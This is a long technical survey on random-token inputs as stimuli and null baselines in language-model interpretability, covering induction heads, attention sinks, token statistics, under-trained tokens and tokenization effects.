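# Random-token inputs as a baseline for interpreting language models

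## Random-token inputs and the reasons for using them

A random-token input is a sequence of tokens drawn at random from a language model's vocabulary rather than taken from human writing. Researchers who study how models work internally use these inputs for two purposes that are easy to confuse. In an early case, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave a small model the same string of random tokens three times in a row to check whether certain components copy patterns from earlier in the input. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses nearly the same kind of test to show that the components it links to users' opinions are not simply copying components.

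### How a model turns tokens into a prediction

A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The models listed in *The Randomness Floor* (2026) have vocabularies ranging from about 32,000 entries (Mistral-7B) to about 256,000 (Gemma-2-27B-IT).

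Most of these models are transformers. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes their computation formally. The model looks up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token in the sequence. A stack of layers then updates the vector at each position, with each layer adding its result to the existing vector. An activation is any number or vector computed along the way. Activations change with the input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

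Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position to another. At position i, a head compares the vector there with the vectors at i and at all earlier positions, and converts the comparisons into attention weights, which are never negative and add up to one. If x_j is the vector at position j and A_ij the weight that position i gives to position j, the head adds

W_O · Σ_{j ≤ i} A_ij · W_V · x_j

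to the vector at position i, where W_V and W_O are matrices of trained weights. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head takes information from (the A_ij) and what it does with that information (the two matrices) are separate matters, so a researcher can measure one without the other. The remaining large component of a layer, the multilayer perceptron, handles each position on its own. Whatever use a transformer makes of earlier tokens therefore passes through its attention heads.

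After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry, then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the weights to assign high probability to the tokens that came next in a large body of text.

A language model computes attention weights, activations and a next-token prediction for any list of valid token numbers, even if the sequence is meaningless. But the model was trained only on text, where strings of random tokens almost never occur. Elhage and colleagues call their random sequence "totally off distribution".

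### Between random tokens and real text

The table lists four kinds of sequence from most to least random, using one short sentence as the real text.

| Input | How to make it | Illustration | What it restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sequence | Draw tokens independently, with every vocabulary entry equally likely | olithic Bris )); unve Norwegian _id plaster ктор 417 | Nothing |
| Frequency-matched random sequence | Draw tokens independently, with the frequencies they have in a corpus | of the , said in a to market the | How common each token is |
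| Shuffled text | Put the tokens of a real passage in random order | glass the a water nurse of patient gave the | Which tokens occur together |
| Real text | Leave the passage alone | the nurse gave the patient a glass of water | Order, and with it syntax and meaning |

The effect of the third step depends on how much text is shuffled together. Shuffling a single passage keeps its topic, so "nurse", "patient" and "glass" still appear near one another. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) instead shuffled each corpus as a whole and then cut it into sequences of 20 tokens. The tokens in each sequence come from unrelated places in the corpus, so the result is statistically almost the same as a frequency-matched random sequence. Both procedures are called shuffling, but only shuffling within a passage preserves anything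 about which words belong together.

Finer steps are also possible. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, uses both a shuffle of individual tokens and a shuffle of whole blocks within a story. The block shuffle keeps the wording inside each block and changes only the order of events.

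"Random tokens" are often not drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) leaves out the 4% most common and the 4% least common tokens. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* samples from the middle of the vocabulary to avoid special tokens, such as those that mark the start of a document. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) puts the 100 most common English tokens in random order, which produces a meaningless sequence of familiar words. These choices affect what a model receives, so readers should check them before comparing two "random-token" results.

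Random characters differ from random tokens. *The Randomness Floor* includes random keyboard characters and nonsense syllables ("bla mup ziq fon") among its neutral prompts. The tokenizer has to build such strings from whatever short pieces fit, so they use only a small and unrepresentative part of the vocabulary.

### Adding one known structure

A repeated random sequence is a random sequence followed by one or more exact copies of itself. The repetition is a single regularity that the researcher adds, and it does not partially restore language, so these sequences do not belong on the scale from random tokens to real text.

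Ji-An and colleagues give an example in which four words repeat in the same order: *light, cat, table, water, light, cat, table, water*. In the first pass, nothing about *cat* makes *table* more likely to come next, so no predictor can do better than chance. The second *cat* is also followed by *table*, but now a model can find the answer earlier in the sequence and nowhere else, so a model that predicts it correctly has used its context.

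*Injecting structural hints* (2023) also pairs a random condition with a random-plus-repetition condition, but uses the sequences as training data rather than test inputs. One artificial language consists of randomly sampled tokens. In another, each run of ten random tokens is immediately followed by a copy. The second language is meant to show how much a model gains from *any* structure that links two tokens, before the experiment tests more complex grammars.

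### Stimulus and null baseline

Researchers put random tokens to two uses, and they read the results in opposite ways.

A random sequence isolates a mechanism by removing every other cue. Suppose we want to test whether a model can copy a pattern from earlier in its input. If a text contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack", the model will very likely continue with "Obama", but it may not be copying. Elhage and colleagues point out that even a model with no layers, which cannot look back at earlier tokens, can learn from its training text that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". Two arbitrary tokens have no such learned association, so if the model predicts the second when the first appears again, it has copied the pattern. Attention heads that do this copying are called induction heads, and the standard way to look for them is to use a repeated random sequence.

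Random sequences can serve as a null baseline against which to compare a measurement on text. Gu and colleagues measured how many of a model's attention heads give the first token of a sequence a large share of their attention (more than 0.3 on average), a pattern known as an attention sink. In LLaMA3-8B Base, an openly available model, 99% of heads did so on natural text and 91% did so on tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Most of the effect therefore does not depend on the meaning of the input. Without the random baseline, it could be mistaken for a response to the way texts begin.

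Other null baselines use real text. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, asked whether different models give attention to the same tokens. For each token they computed how much attention it receives from a whole model, then correlated these profiles across 67 models. Each model's profile correlated at 0.87 with the shared profile of the others on the same document, but at only 0.02 with their shared profile on a different document. The agreement therefore depends on the particular document. Mismatched documents cannot show whether it also depends on the document being language, but random tokens could. Each null baseline rules out only the explanation it was designed to test. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* includes a table that lists each control with the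 rival explanation it addresses. The token shuffle addresses the possibility that the words alone, without their natural order, account for the result.

The meaning of a high reading on random tokens depends on how they are used. If they are a stimulus, the high reading is the finding, since the mechanism works with every other cue removed. If they are a null baseline, it suggests that the measurement on text depends less on language than it seemed to. An input suited to one use can be unsuitable for the other. For example, a repeated random sequence is a poor null baseline for copying because it contains the structure of interest by design, while an unrepeated one is a poor stimulus because it contains nothing to copy.

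A score measured on a stimulus also needs a comparison value, which is often calculated rather than measured on a second input. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* uses zero as the null value for its copying test. The test input is a sequence of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again, and the score is the share of attention that a head gives to the one correct earlier token. A head that spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens would score between 0.01 and 0.02, so zero is a close enough approximation.

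### Why researchers choose random tokens

Elhage and colleagues use random tokens to remove learned associations, so that a head cannot rely on the normal statistics of which token follows which. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) adds a subtler alternative explanation for apparent pattern matching. A head might search the context for any plausible continuation and copy it, whether or not it followed the current token before. This could look like pattern matching on ordinary text, but not on random tokens, where no continuation is more plausible than another. A random draw can still put two associated tokens side by side, which is one reason to average over many sequences.

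A uniform random sequence is useful as a null baseline because the researcher knows it contains no grammar, topic or argument, so nothing measured on it can be a response to these. The researcher cannot assume this of real text, even if the text is dull or simple.

The correct answer is also known by construction. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the best possible guess in the first pass of a repeated random sequence is right once in 128,000 times, while a perfect copier would be right almost every time in the second pass. The researcher knows which earlier position holds the answer and can check whether an attention head attends there. An accidental repeat within the random part would make the answer ambiguous, because the repeated token would have two different successors, but the chance of any repeat among 50 tokens from a vocabulary of that size is only about 1%. *In-Context Learning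 in Speech Language Models* (2026) excludes such repeats by requiring 50 unique tokens.

A study that uses real text has to choose which text, and the choice may affect the result. Maiorca and colleagues used 850 documents from 17 domains, and Cheng and colleagues repeated their measurements on three corpora. Uniform random tokens require only a vocabulary, and *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* describes the method as "task-agnostic". The advantage is clearest when the tokens are not words. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* examines SpiritLM, a model that reads both text tokens and tokens standing for speech sounds, and applies one recipe to random text tokens, random speech tokens and a mixture of the two, without needing a matching pair of corpora. Frequency-matched sequences and shuffled text lack this advantage, because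 both take their frequencies from a particular corpus.

Finally, the supply of random sequences is practically unlimited. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of different 50-token sequences has 256 digits, so a researcher can always draw new ones, and none of them will have been in the training data. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses the same 10,000 random sequences to track attention heads across training checkpoints. Other studies use far fewer, with 30 in the work on sycophancy and five in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*.

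Ji-An and colleagues have another reason, from psychology. In free-recall experiments, people study a list of random words and then repeat as many as they can in any order. These lists are random for much the same purpose as random-token inputs, and giving them to a model allows a direct comparison with human memory.

### From random tokens back to text

These advantages all come from leaving out natural language, which is what language models are built to process. Whether that matters depends on the mechanism being studied. Elhage and colleagues argue that a head that copies patterns does not depend on which tokens make up the pattern, and can work on very different inputs as long as tokens that occurred together before are likely to occur together again. If they are right, success on random tokens is strong evidence of a general ability, because random tokens are about the hardest test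 available.

A head that can copy repeated random tokens may not usually copy in natural text, though. The LessWrong post *some common confusion about induction heads*, which draws on six months of interpretability research at Redwood Research, argues that behaviour on repeated random tokens reveals little about what a head does in general. Its author suspects that some heads process natural text in complicated ways and fall back on copying only when random input leaves them nothing else to use. A commenter raised the opposite possibility, that some heads copy patterns in text but stay inactive on random tokens because the input is so strange. The random-token test would describe the first kind of head too narrowly and miss the second kind entirely.

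One safeguard is to begin with text. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) first identified the heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete a certain type of English sentence, then used random tokens to check the roles it had assigned to some of them. Many other studies select heads using random tokens alone. Their conclusions depend on which properties of a model's behaviour on text researchers can learn from inputs that the model would almost never encounter, and tests on random tokens cannot answer that question by themselves.

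## How uniform random sequences differ statistically from text

Arithmetic is enough to show how much random tokens differ from text. The calculations in this section use the 50,257-entry vocabulary of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. A larger vocabulary would change the numbers but not the direction of any comparison.

### Information per token

Entropy measures how unpredictable a draw from a probability distribution is. For a distribution p over tokens it is

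H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is the natural logarithm (one bit is 0.693 nats). Entropy is highest when all V entries are equally likely, and it then equals log V. For GPT-2's vocabulary this is 15.6 bits, or 10.8 nats. Every token of a uniform random sequence carries that much information, and knowing the earlier tokens does not reduce it.

Text carries less information per token than a uniform random sequence, partly because some tokens are far more common than others. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the rth most common word is roughly proportional to r^(−α), where α is typically close to 1 for natural language (Berman, 2025, *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models*). If GPT-2's tokens followed this law with α = 1, their frequencies would have an entropy of 10.9 bits, or 7.6 nats. This estimate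 comes from the law rather than a corpus, and real token frequencies depart from the law, especially among the rarest tokens.

Context reduces the figure further. A model's loss is the average of −log p(x) over the actual next tokens, so it measures how much information each token carries for the model, given the preceding text. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports losses on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The average loss per test passage was 369 bits for the smallest GPT-2 model and 248 bits for Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model from 2024. With about 54 words per passage, these are 6.9 and 4.6 bits per word. The loss per token cannot be higher, since every word takes at least one token. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports a perplexity of 29.77 for a small model on web text. Perplexity is the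 exponential of the loss in nats, so the loss is 3.4 nats, or 4.9 bits, per token.

Five bits per token is therefore a reasonable round figure for text, and the calculations below assume it. It is probably too high, because no model predicts perfectly and a model's expected loss is at least the true entropy. With this figure, a uniform token carries 10.6 bits more than a token of text. Unequal token frequencies account for about 4.7 bits of the difference, and context accounts for the other 5.9.

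### Why a good model does worse than chance

Suppose a model has read part of a uniform random sequence and gives probability p(x) to each possible next token x. The next token is equally likely to be any of the V entries, whatever came before. The expected loss in nats is then

−(1/V) Σ ln p(x) = ln V + (1/V) Σ ln [(1/V) / p(x)] = ln V + KL(U‖p),

where U is the uniform distribution. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative. The probabilities p(x) average 1/V, and the average of their logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of their average, so the expected loss cannot fall below ln V. It equals ln V only if the model gives every token the same probability.

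Any confidence therefore raises the expected loss. Suppose a model puts 90% of its probability on one token and spreads the rest evenly. The favoured token almost never comes next, and every other token has a tenth of the probability it has under U, so the expected loss is ln V + ln 10, or about 13.1 nats. At 99% confidence it is 15.4 nats.

A model can do worse than uniform guessing on random tokens without being confident about any single token. A predictor that ignores context and gives each token its Zipf frequency has an expected loss of 12.3 nats on uniform tokens, because half of them come from the rarer half of the vocabulary, to which it assigns low probability. Its perplexity is about 210,000, four times the size of the vocabulary. We should therefore expect a loss above 10.8 nats, the loss from uniform guessing, from any model that has learned which tokens are common and still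 relies on that knowledge to some extent when the input stops looking like text, so such a loss does not indicate a malfunction.

### How little the two kinds of input overlap

The entropy figures also give a rough count of the sequences a source is likely to produce. If a source produces h bits per token, most sequences of n tokens from it have a probability near 2^(−nh), so about 2^(nh) typical sequences account for nearly all its output. The approximation is exact only in the limit of long sequences, but it gives the right scale for short ones.

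At the assumed 5 bits a token, about 2^100 of the 2^312 possible 20-token sequences in GPT-2's vocabulary are typical texts. A uniform draw therefore produces a typical text with probability 2^(−212), or about one in 10^64. The assumption hardly matters here, since at 7 bits a token the chance would still be about one in 10^52.

Uniform random sequences do not come from the small region of possible sequences that contains the model's training sentences. This differs from being absent from the training data. Most new 20-token sentences are also absent, but they come from that region, and models handle them well.

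### Repetition

A 50-token sequence has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs of positions. In a uniform random sequence, the two tokens in any pair match with probability 1/50,257, so the expected number of matching pairs is 0.024. About one sequence in 41 contains a repeated token.

A uniform random sequence without an added copy contains almost nothing an induction head can use. Longer sequences help only slightly. A thousand uniform tokens contain about ten pairs of identical tokens, but the tokens that follow the two occurrences match only once in 50,257 cases, so copying would almost always predict the wrong token.

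Tokens repeat often in text, and much of this repetition follows from their frequencies alone. If we draw 50 tokens independently with Zipf frequencies, the expected number of matching pairs is about 15. This number depends heavily on the most common token, which makes up 8.8% of all text under Zipf's law with α = 1 and accounts for nine of the expected pairs.

Matching the token frequencies of real text makes individual tokens repeat, but adjacent pairs still rarely do. In the same 50 Zipf-distributed tokens, the expected number of repeated pairs is only about 0.2. A copying head would find plenty of earlier occurrences to attend to, but the tokens that followed them would not help predict the next one. In real text they often do help, because names and phrases recur whole. A frequency-matched random sequence can therefore activate a copying mechanism even though copying does not improve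 prediction, while a uniform one mostly fails to activate it.

### Rare and under-trained tokens

Under Zipf's law with α = 1, the 4,400 most common tokens make up 79% of text but only 9% of a uniform random sequence. Every other token is more common in a uniform sequence than in text. The rarer half of the vocabulary makes up about 6% of text but half of a uniform sequence.

Zipf's law is weak evidence of linguistic structure, because random typing also produces a version of it. Berman derives this from a model in which someone types letters and spaces at random. Longer words are individually less probable, but there are exponentially more of them, and the two effects combine into a power law. With 26 equally likely letters and a space about every sixth character, the exponent α is 1.06. Random typing thus produces "words" with roughly natural frequencies, while uniform sampling from a tokenizer's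 vocabulary does not, which is another reason to distinguish random characters from random tokens.

The rarest real tokens are much rarer than Zipf's law predicts. With α = 1, the most common of 50,257 tokens would appear about 50,000 times as often as the least common. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) plots token counts in OLMo's public training data, and they span ten orders of magnitude.

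Some tokens hardly appear in training because developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often on different text. Byte-pair encoding, the method GPT-2 uses, builds long tokens by merging shorter ones and keeps the intermediate pieces. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains the fragment "TheNitrome", left over from the username "TheNitromeFan". A model given such a token may produce garbled or invented output.

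To find under-trained tokens, Land and Bartolo start from the model's weights. GPT-2 uses the same vector for a token when reading it and when scoring it as a possible next token. Training pushes the vectors of tokens that are never the correct next token in a common direction, which lets the model give them very low scores. The method therefore averages the vectors of some tokens known to be unused and ranks the rest of the vocabulary by how closely each token's vector matches the direction of that average. For models with separate input vectors, it looks for unusually short input vectors instead. It then tests the top 2% of candidates with repetitive prompts that would make the model produce an ordinary token with high probability. A candidate counts as under-trained if its probability stays below 1%.

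The table gives some of the counts, with the chance that a uniform draw of 50 tokens includes at least one confirmed token.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained tokens | Share of vocabulary | Chance of at least one in 50 uniform draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% | 1% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 50,257 | 49 | 0.10% | 5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% | 6% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% | 18% |
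| Llama3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% | 20% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.2% | 46% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.6% | 56% |

GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but has more under-trained tokens than GPT-2, probably because its training data differ more from the text the tokenizer was trained on. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, has very few. These counts are lower bounds because the search leaves out tokens that contain only part of a character's bytes and tokens that the tokenizer can never produce from text. A uniform draw can include both kinds.

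These tokens can distort a test of copying because, by definition, a model will not repeat them when prompted to. If one appears in a repeated random sequence, an attention head may attend to the correct earlier position and the model may still give the token almost no probability. Scoring attention would then record a success at that position, while scoring predictions would record a failure. Averaging over many sequences dilutes the effect, and leaving out the rarest tokens mostly removes it. Dropping the least common 4%, as one of the induction-head studies did with its own models, would exclude about 2,000 entries from GPT-2's vocabulary, far more than the 49 or 67 confirmed cases.

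### Sequences that the tokenizer would not produce

A more basic difference is in how tokens fit together. Byte-pair encoding splits a string into bytes and then joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of merge rules, applied in a fixed order. As *Broken Tokens?* (2025) points out, the same text always yields the same tokens, but many different token sequences decode to the same text. For example, " cat" (with its leading space) is normally one token, but a space token followed by "cat" decodes to the same string.

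Vieira and colleagues call a token sequence canonical if it is the one the tokenizer would produce for the same text. One can test this by decoding the sequence to a string, encoding the string, and checking whether the original tokens come back. With GPT-2's tokenizer, "th" followed by "e" comes back as the single token "the". "Th" followed by "ing" comes back as "T" and "hing", which is still two tokens but split in a different place.

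Random sequences often run word fragments together. *Layer by Layer* (2025) replaces every token in a sentence about gold dollars with one drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, and the result includes the string "minorensteinorianmega". The string does not record the original token boundaries, so a tokenizer applying its merge rules may split it elsewhere. Tokens that hold only part of a character's bytes may also fail to decode to valid text, and many software libraries hide this error by dropping the bytes or substituting a placeholder.

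The chance that a random sequence survives decoding and re-encoding falls quickly with length. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) explains why, for pure byte-pair encoding, a sequence is canonical if and only if every pair of adjacent tokens is canonical. If a merge would cross the boundary between two tokens, the tokenizer must produce a token that spans the boundary, since it never undoes a merge. Otherwise, it in effect encodes the two sides separately. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) proves a related result for three common types of tokenizer, showing that adding tokens to a non-canonical sequence can never make it canonical.

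If a share c of uniformly drawn token pairs is canonical, a uniformly drawn sequence of n tokens is canonical with a probability of roughly c^(n−1). For 50 tokens, this is 61% if c = 0.99, 8% if c = 0.95 and 0.6% if c = 0.90. These values of c are illustrative, not measured, but c can be measured for a given tokenizer by encoding the text of a few thousand random pairs. The exponential decline does not depend on these values, because Vieira and colleagues note that the canonical share of all token sequences falls exponentially with length, and a uniform draw is equally likely to pick any sequence of a given length. For GPT-2 the pairwise rule is only approximate, because its tokenizer first cuts text into chunks at spaces and punctuation, and whether two newline tokens merge can depend on what follows them.

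Sequences that models write are much more often canonical, meaning that encoding their text again gives the same tokens. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) sampled 2,048 completions in each of several settings and compared their tokens with a fresh encoding of the same text. For Qwen3-1.7B, between one and eight completions per setting differed. For the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B on school mathematics problems, 4.1% to 5.2% differed. Models learn from canonical sequences and mostly continue them canonically, even over whole answers, while uniform sampling does nothing to avoid adjacent tokens that the tokenizer would have encoded differently.

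Non-canonical sequences never occur in training data encoded by the same tokenizer, and this affects a model's predictions even when the text makes sense. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, the small model's perplexity rose from 30 on normally encoded web text to 98 and 475 under two settings that split the same text in non-canonical ways (a loss of 3.4, 4.6 and 6.2 nats, respectively). A version of the model trained on randomly split text had a perplexity of 30 in the second setting, so lack of exposure explains most of the penalty. Part of a high loss on random tokens may therefore come from unfamiliar token boundaries rather than missing meaning. However, *Broken Tokens?* found that language models remain robust on practical tasks when their input has a non-canonical encoding, so they can largely recover the meaning when it is still there.

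Researchers usually feed token numbers to the model directly, so the model receives exactly what they drew. If a program instead stores the sequence as text or sends it to a service that accepts only strings, the number of tokens may change when the text is tokenized again. The second copy in a repeated sequence may then no longer begin where the researchers expect. They can reduce this problem by drawing only tokens that consist of a space followed by letters. GPT-2's tokenizer does not merge across the start of a new word, so these sequences normally keep the same tokens, but the sample is less varied.

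### What frequency matching and shuffling remove

Frequency-matched sampling draws each token in proportion to its frequency in text. This removes the excess of rare tokens, including nearly all under-trained ones, and restores the repetition of common tokens. But each token is still drawn independently of the others, so there are about 2^218 typical sequences of 20 tokens, compared with 2^100 for text of the same length.

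Shuffling the tokens of a single passage preserves more of its statistics than drawing tokens at random. Twenty different tokens have about 2^61 possible orders, so shuffling adds at most 61 bits to the original 100, or about 3 bits per token. It also preserves exactly how many times each token occurs in the passage, including repeats of a topic word such as "nurse" that is rare in the corpus.

| Property | Uniform random | Frequency-matched | Shuffled 20-token passage | Real text |
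|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per token | 15.6 | About 10.9 | At most about 8 | About 5 (assumed) |
| Share of tokens from the rarer half of the vocabulary | 50% | About 6% | Same as the passage | About 6% |
| Repeated single tokens | Almost none | Many, mostly very common tokens | Same as the passage | Many, including topic words |
| Repeated phrases | Almost none | Few | Mostly broken up | Common |
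| Canonical token sequence | Not reliably | Not reliably | Not reliably | Yes |

Both methods still produce unnatural token boundaries when applied to the model's own tokens, because a word ending such as "ing" can follow any token. Shuffling whole words before encoding them avoids this. Cheng and colleagues measured their sequences in typographic tokens (units of the written text), so their shuffled sequences probably reached each model in canonical form. Shuffling GPT-2's tokens would have broken up words as well as reordering them, so a comparison with real text would have mixed the two effects.

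## Measured differences in model outputs and internal states

Arithmetic gives a lower bound on a model's loss on uniform random tokens, but only measurement can show what the model computes while reading them. Each study below ran trained models on ordinary text and on some kind of meaningless input. Together they used six kinds: random characters, optimised token strings, uniform random tokens, one token repeated many times, and two sorts of shuffled text. Results for one kind may not hold for another.

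### How concentrated the predictions are

*The Randomness Floor* measures how far a model's next-token distribution is from uniform. For a distribution p with entropy H(p) over V tokens, its Entropic Deviation is

ED(p) = KL(p‖U) / ln V = 1 − H(p) / ln V.

ED is 0 if all tokens are equally likely and 1 if a single token has all the probability. Dividing by ln V allows comparisons between models with different vocabularies.

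The study covers 31,200 generated texts from seven models. It mainly compares three instruction-tuned transformers (Gemma-2 27B, Qwen-2.5 32B and Llama-3.3 70B) with Mamba2-2.7B, a state space model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Four of the nine prompt categories are meaningful (Wikipedia excerpts, news, fiction and code). The other five are meant to be neutral, but none is a random-token sequence. The model wrote about 500 tokens after each prompt, and the reported ED is the average over those positions.

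| Prompt | Three transformers, mean ED | Mamba2, mean ED |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful (four categories) | 0.338 | 0.670 |
| Neutral (five categories) | 0.297 | 0.620 |
| – Empty string | 0.314 | 0.704 |
| – Stub such as "The" | 0.312 | 0.659 |
| – Request for random output | 0.308 | 0.665 |
| – Nonsense syllables | 0.286 | 0.535 |
| – Random characters | 0.268 | 0.540 |

Mean concentration with neutral prompts is 87% to 89% of the mean with meaningful prompts in the transformers, and 93% in Mamba2. *The Randomness Floor* concludes that most of the concentration comes from the trained weights and that the prompt's content adds 7% to 13%.

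This is doubtful because the neutral mean combines very different inputs. Random characters, the category closest to random tokens, give 79% of the meaningful value in the transformers and 81% in Mamba2. An empty string gives Mamba2 more concentrated predictions than real text does, which is unsurprising because the start of a document is a normal situation for a language model.

Averaging over generated text is a bigger problem because, after the first few dozen tokens, most of what the model reads is its own writing. The neutral condition therefore mainly measures how a model continues after a strange opening, rather than what it predicts while reading meaningless input. A model that quickly starts to write normal prose would produce a high "intrinsic" share even if the random characters had completely flattened its first few predictions.

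The percentages also depend on measuring from a uniform distribution. Mamba2's ED of 0.670 corresponds to an average entropy of 3.6 nats, equivalent to choosing among 36 equally likely tokens. Its ED of 0.540 after random characters corresponds to 5.0 nats, or about 145 tokens. The 19% fall in ED is therefore a fourfold increase in the effective number of options. A predictor that ignored context and gave each token its Zipf frequency would have an ED of 0.31 with a vocabulary of 150,000. That is 92% of the transformers' value on meaningful prompts, so we would expect a high percentage from almost any predictor that has learned which tokens are common.

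The transformer values are hard to believe in any case. For Qwen-2.5 32B, an ED of 0.333 on meaningful prompts corresponds to 8.0 nats, or a choice among about 2,900 equally likely tokens. That is about a hundred times the perplexity of 30 that the small model mentioned earlier had on web text, though a model with 32 billion parameters should be more certain than the small one. The spread is also odd. Within a generated text, the transformers' ED has an average standard deviation of 0.44, close to the maximum of 0.47 for a quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of about 0.32. ED must therefore be near 0 at most positions and near 1 at most of the others.

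One mixture that fits these figures has an ED of exactly 0 at two-thirds of the positions and 0.93 at the rest. An ED of 0.93 is plausible for a large model writing text. An ED of 0 means a perfectly uniform distribution, which is implausible but would result if missing logits were stored as zeros. This would also help explain why temperature, which normally flattens or sharpens predictions, hardly changed the transformers' ED. This explanation is inferred from summary statistics, and someone should be able to check it using the published code and data. Until then, the Mamba2 figures are more credible. They suggest that random characters make predictions noticeably less concentrated, even when most of the averaged positions follow the model's own text.

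### Nonsense that makes a model more certain

Meaningless input does not always flatten predictions. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) compared prompts written by people with prompts found by optimisation, using two small models from 2022, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b. The models had to complete facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. An algorithm called AutoPrompt searched the vocabulary for five tokens that made the correct answers as likely as possible. For continents, it found a string that included "Antarctica" and "sequelsStationrough". A second algorithm, OptiPrompt, searched for five input vectors that did not have to match real tokens. The table gives the averages for OPT-350m.

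| Measure | Human prompts | Optimised tokens | Optimised vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.5% | 43.4% | 54.9% |
| Perplexity of the prompt | 600 | 40,900 | Not computed |
| Share of attention weights needed to reach 90% of the total | 34.4% | 30.0% | 23.2% |
| Entropy of the answer distribution | 5.0 | 4.3 | 2.1 |

Uniform guessing over OPT's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,265, so the optimised token strings were nearly as unpredictable to the model as uniform random tokens. Yet the model's answer distribution was more concentrated after these strings than after normal English. A study of random tokens therefore needs to report, as separate quantities, how improbable the input is and how uncertain the model is after reading it.

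Attention was also more concentrated on the optimised prompts in OPT-350m. In OPT-1.3b, the next model size, the averages were 30.8%, 28.7% and 29.4%. These differences are far smaller than the spread between templates, so the attention result may not extend even to that model.

The clearest internal difference was in the units of the feed-forward layers (multilayer perceptrons). Kervadec and colleagues scored the overlap between the units that two prompts activate, from 0 to 100. Prompts of the same type scored between 33 and 66, and prompts of different types between 13 and 26. A simple linear classifier could distinguish the types using the activations of any layer. Among human prompts for OPT-350m, pairs that activated similar units also tended to give the same answers (a correlation of 0.66). Between human prompts and optimised token strings, this correlation was 0.01, so the model could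 reach the same answer through largely different units.

This comparison suggests that researchers who use unnatural input to find the components behind an ability may not find the ones the model uses on natural text. The optimised prompts differ from human ones in two ways, because they are ungrammatical and were selected for their effect on the answer, and the comparison cannot show which difference caused the result. Random tokens are also ungrammatical but are not selected for their effect, so the result is only indirect evidence about them.

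### Attention to the first token

Attention sinks provide a more direct comparison, since Gu and colleagues used actual uniform random sequences. On an input of T tokens, a head's average attention to the first token is

α = (1/T) Σ_{i=1}^{T} A_i1.

where A_i1 is the weight from position i. The sink metric is the share of heads with an α above 0.3, a threshold that is arbitrary but fairly strict. On a 64-token input, a head that spread its attention evenly over the available positions would have an α of 0.07.

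The table compares natural text, tokens drawn uniformly at random, and a single random token repeated to fill the input. This last input differs from the repeated random sequences used to find induction heads, which contain many different tokens.

| Model | Natural text | Uniform random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
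| LLaMA2-7B Base | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B Base | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

In all four models, most heads still have a sink on random tokens. In Mistral-7B, however, the share of heads with a sink falls by 22 percentage points, or about 230 of the model's 1,024 heads. Changing the topic of the text has no comparable effect. Gu and colleagues found similar values across 17 domains, including court opinions, program code and emails.

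Equal percentages would not show that attention is unchanged either, because some heads could gain a sink while others lost one. A head whose α fell from 0.9 to 0.35 would also still count as having a sink, while one whose α fell from 0.31 to 0.29 would not. Showing that random input leaves the sink unchanged requires comparing α head by head.

The attention sink persists on random tokens, but the model learns it by training on text. In a small model that Gu and colleagues trained, the sink appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps.

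### Why the sink disappears when one token repeats

Mistral and the LLaMA models represent position by rotating the two vectors that a head compares, called the query (from the position that is attending) and the key (from the position it may attend to). They add nothing about position to the vectors that pass from layer to layer. Gu and colleagues use this to prove that every position in a single-token input has the same activations:

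1. Every position starts with the same vector, because the token is the same.
2. An attention head takes a weighted average of vectors computed from these. An average of identical vectors is that same vector, whatever the weights are.
3. The feed-forward layer then receives the same input at every position and produces the same output.
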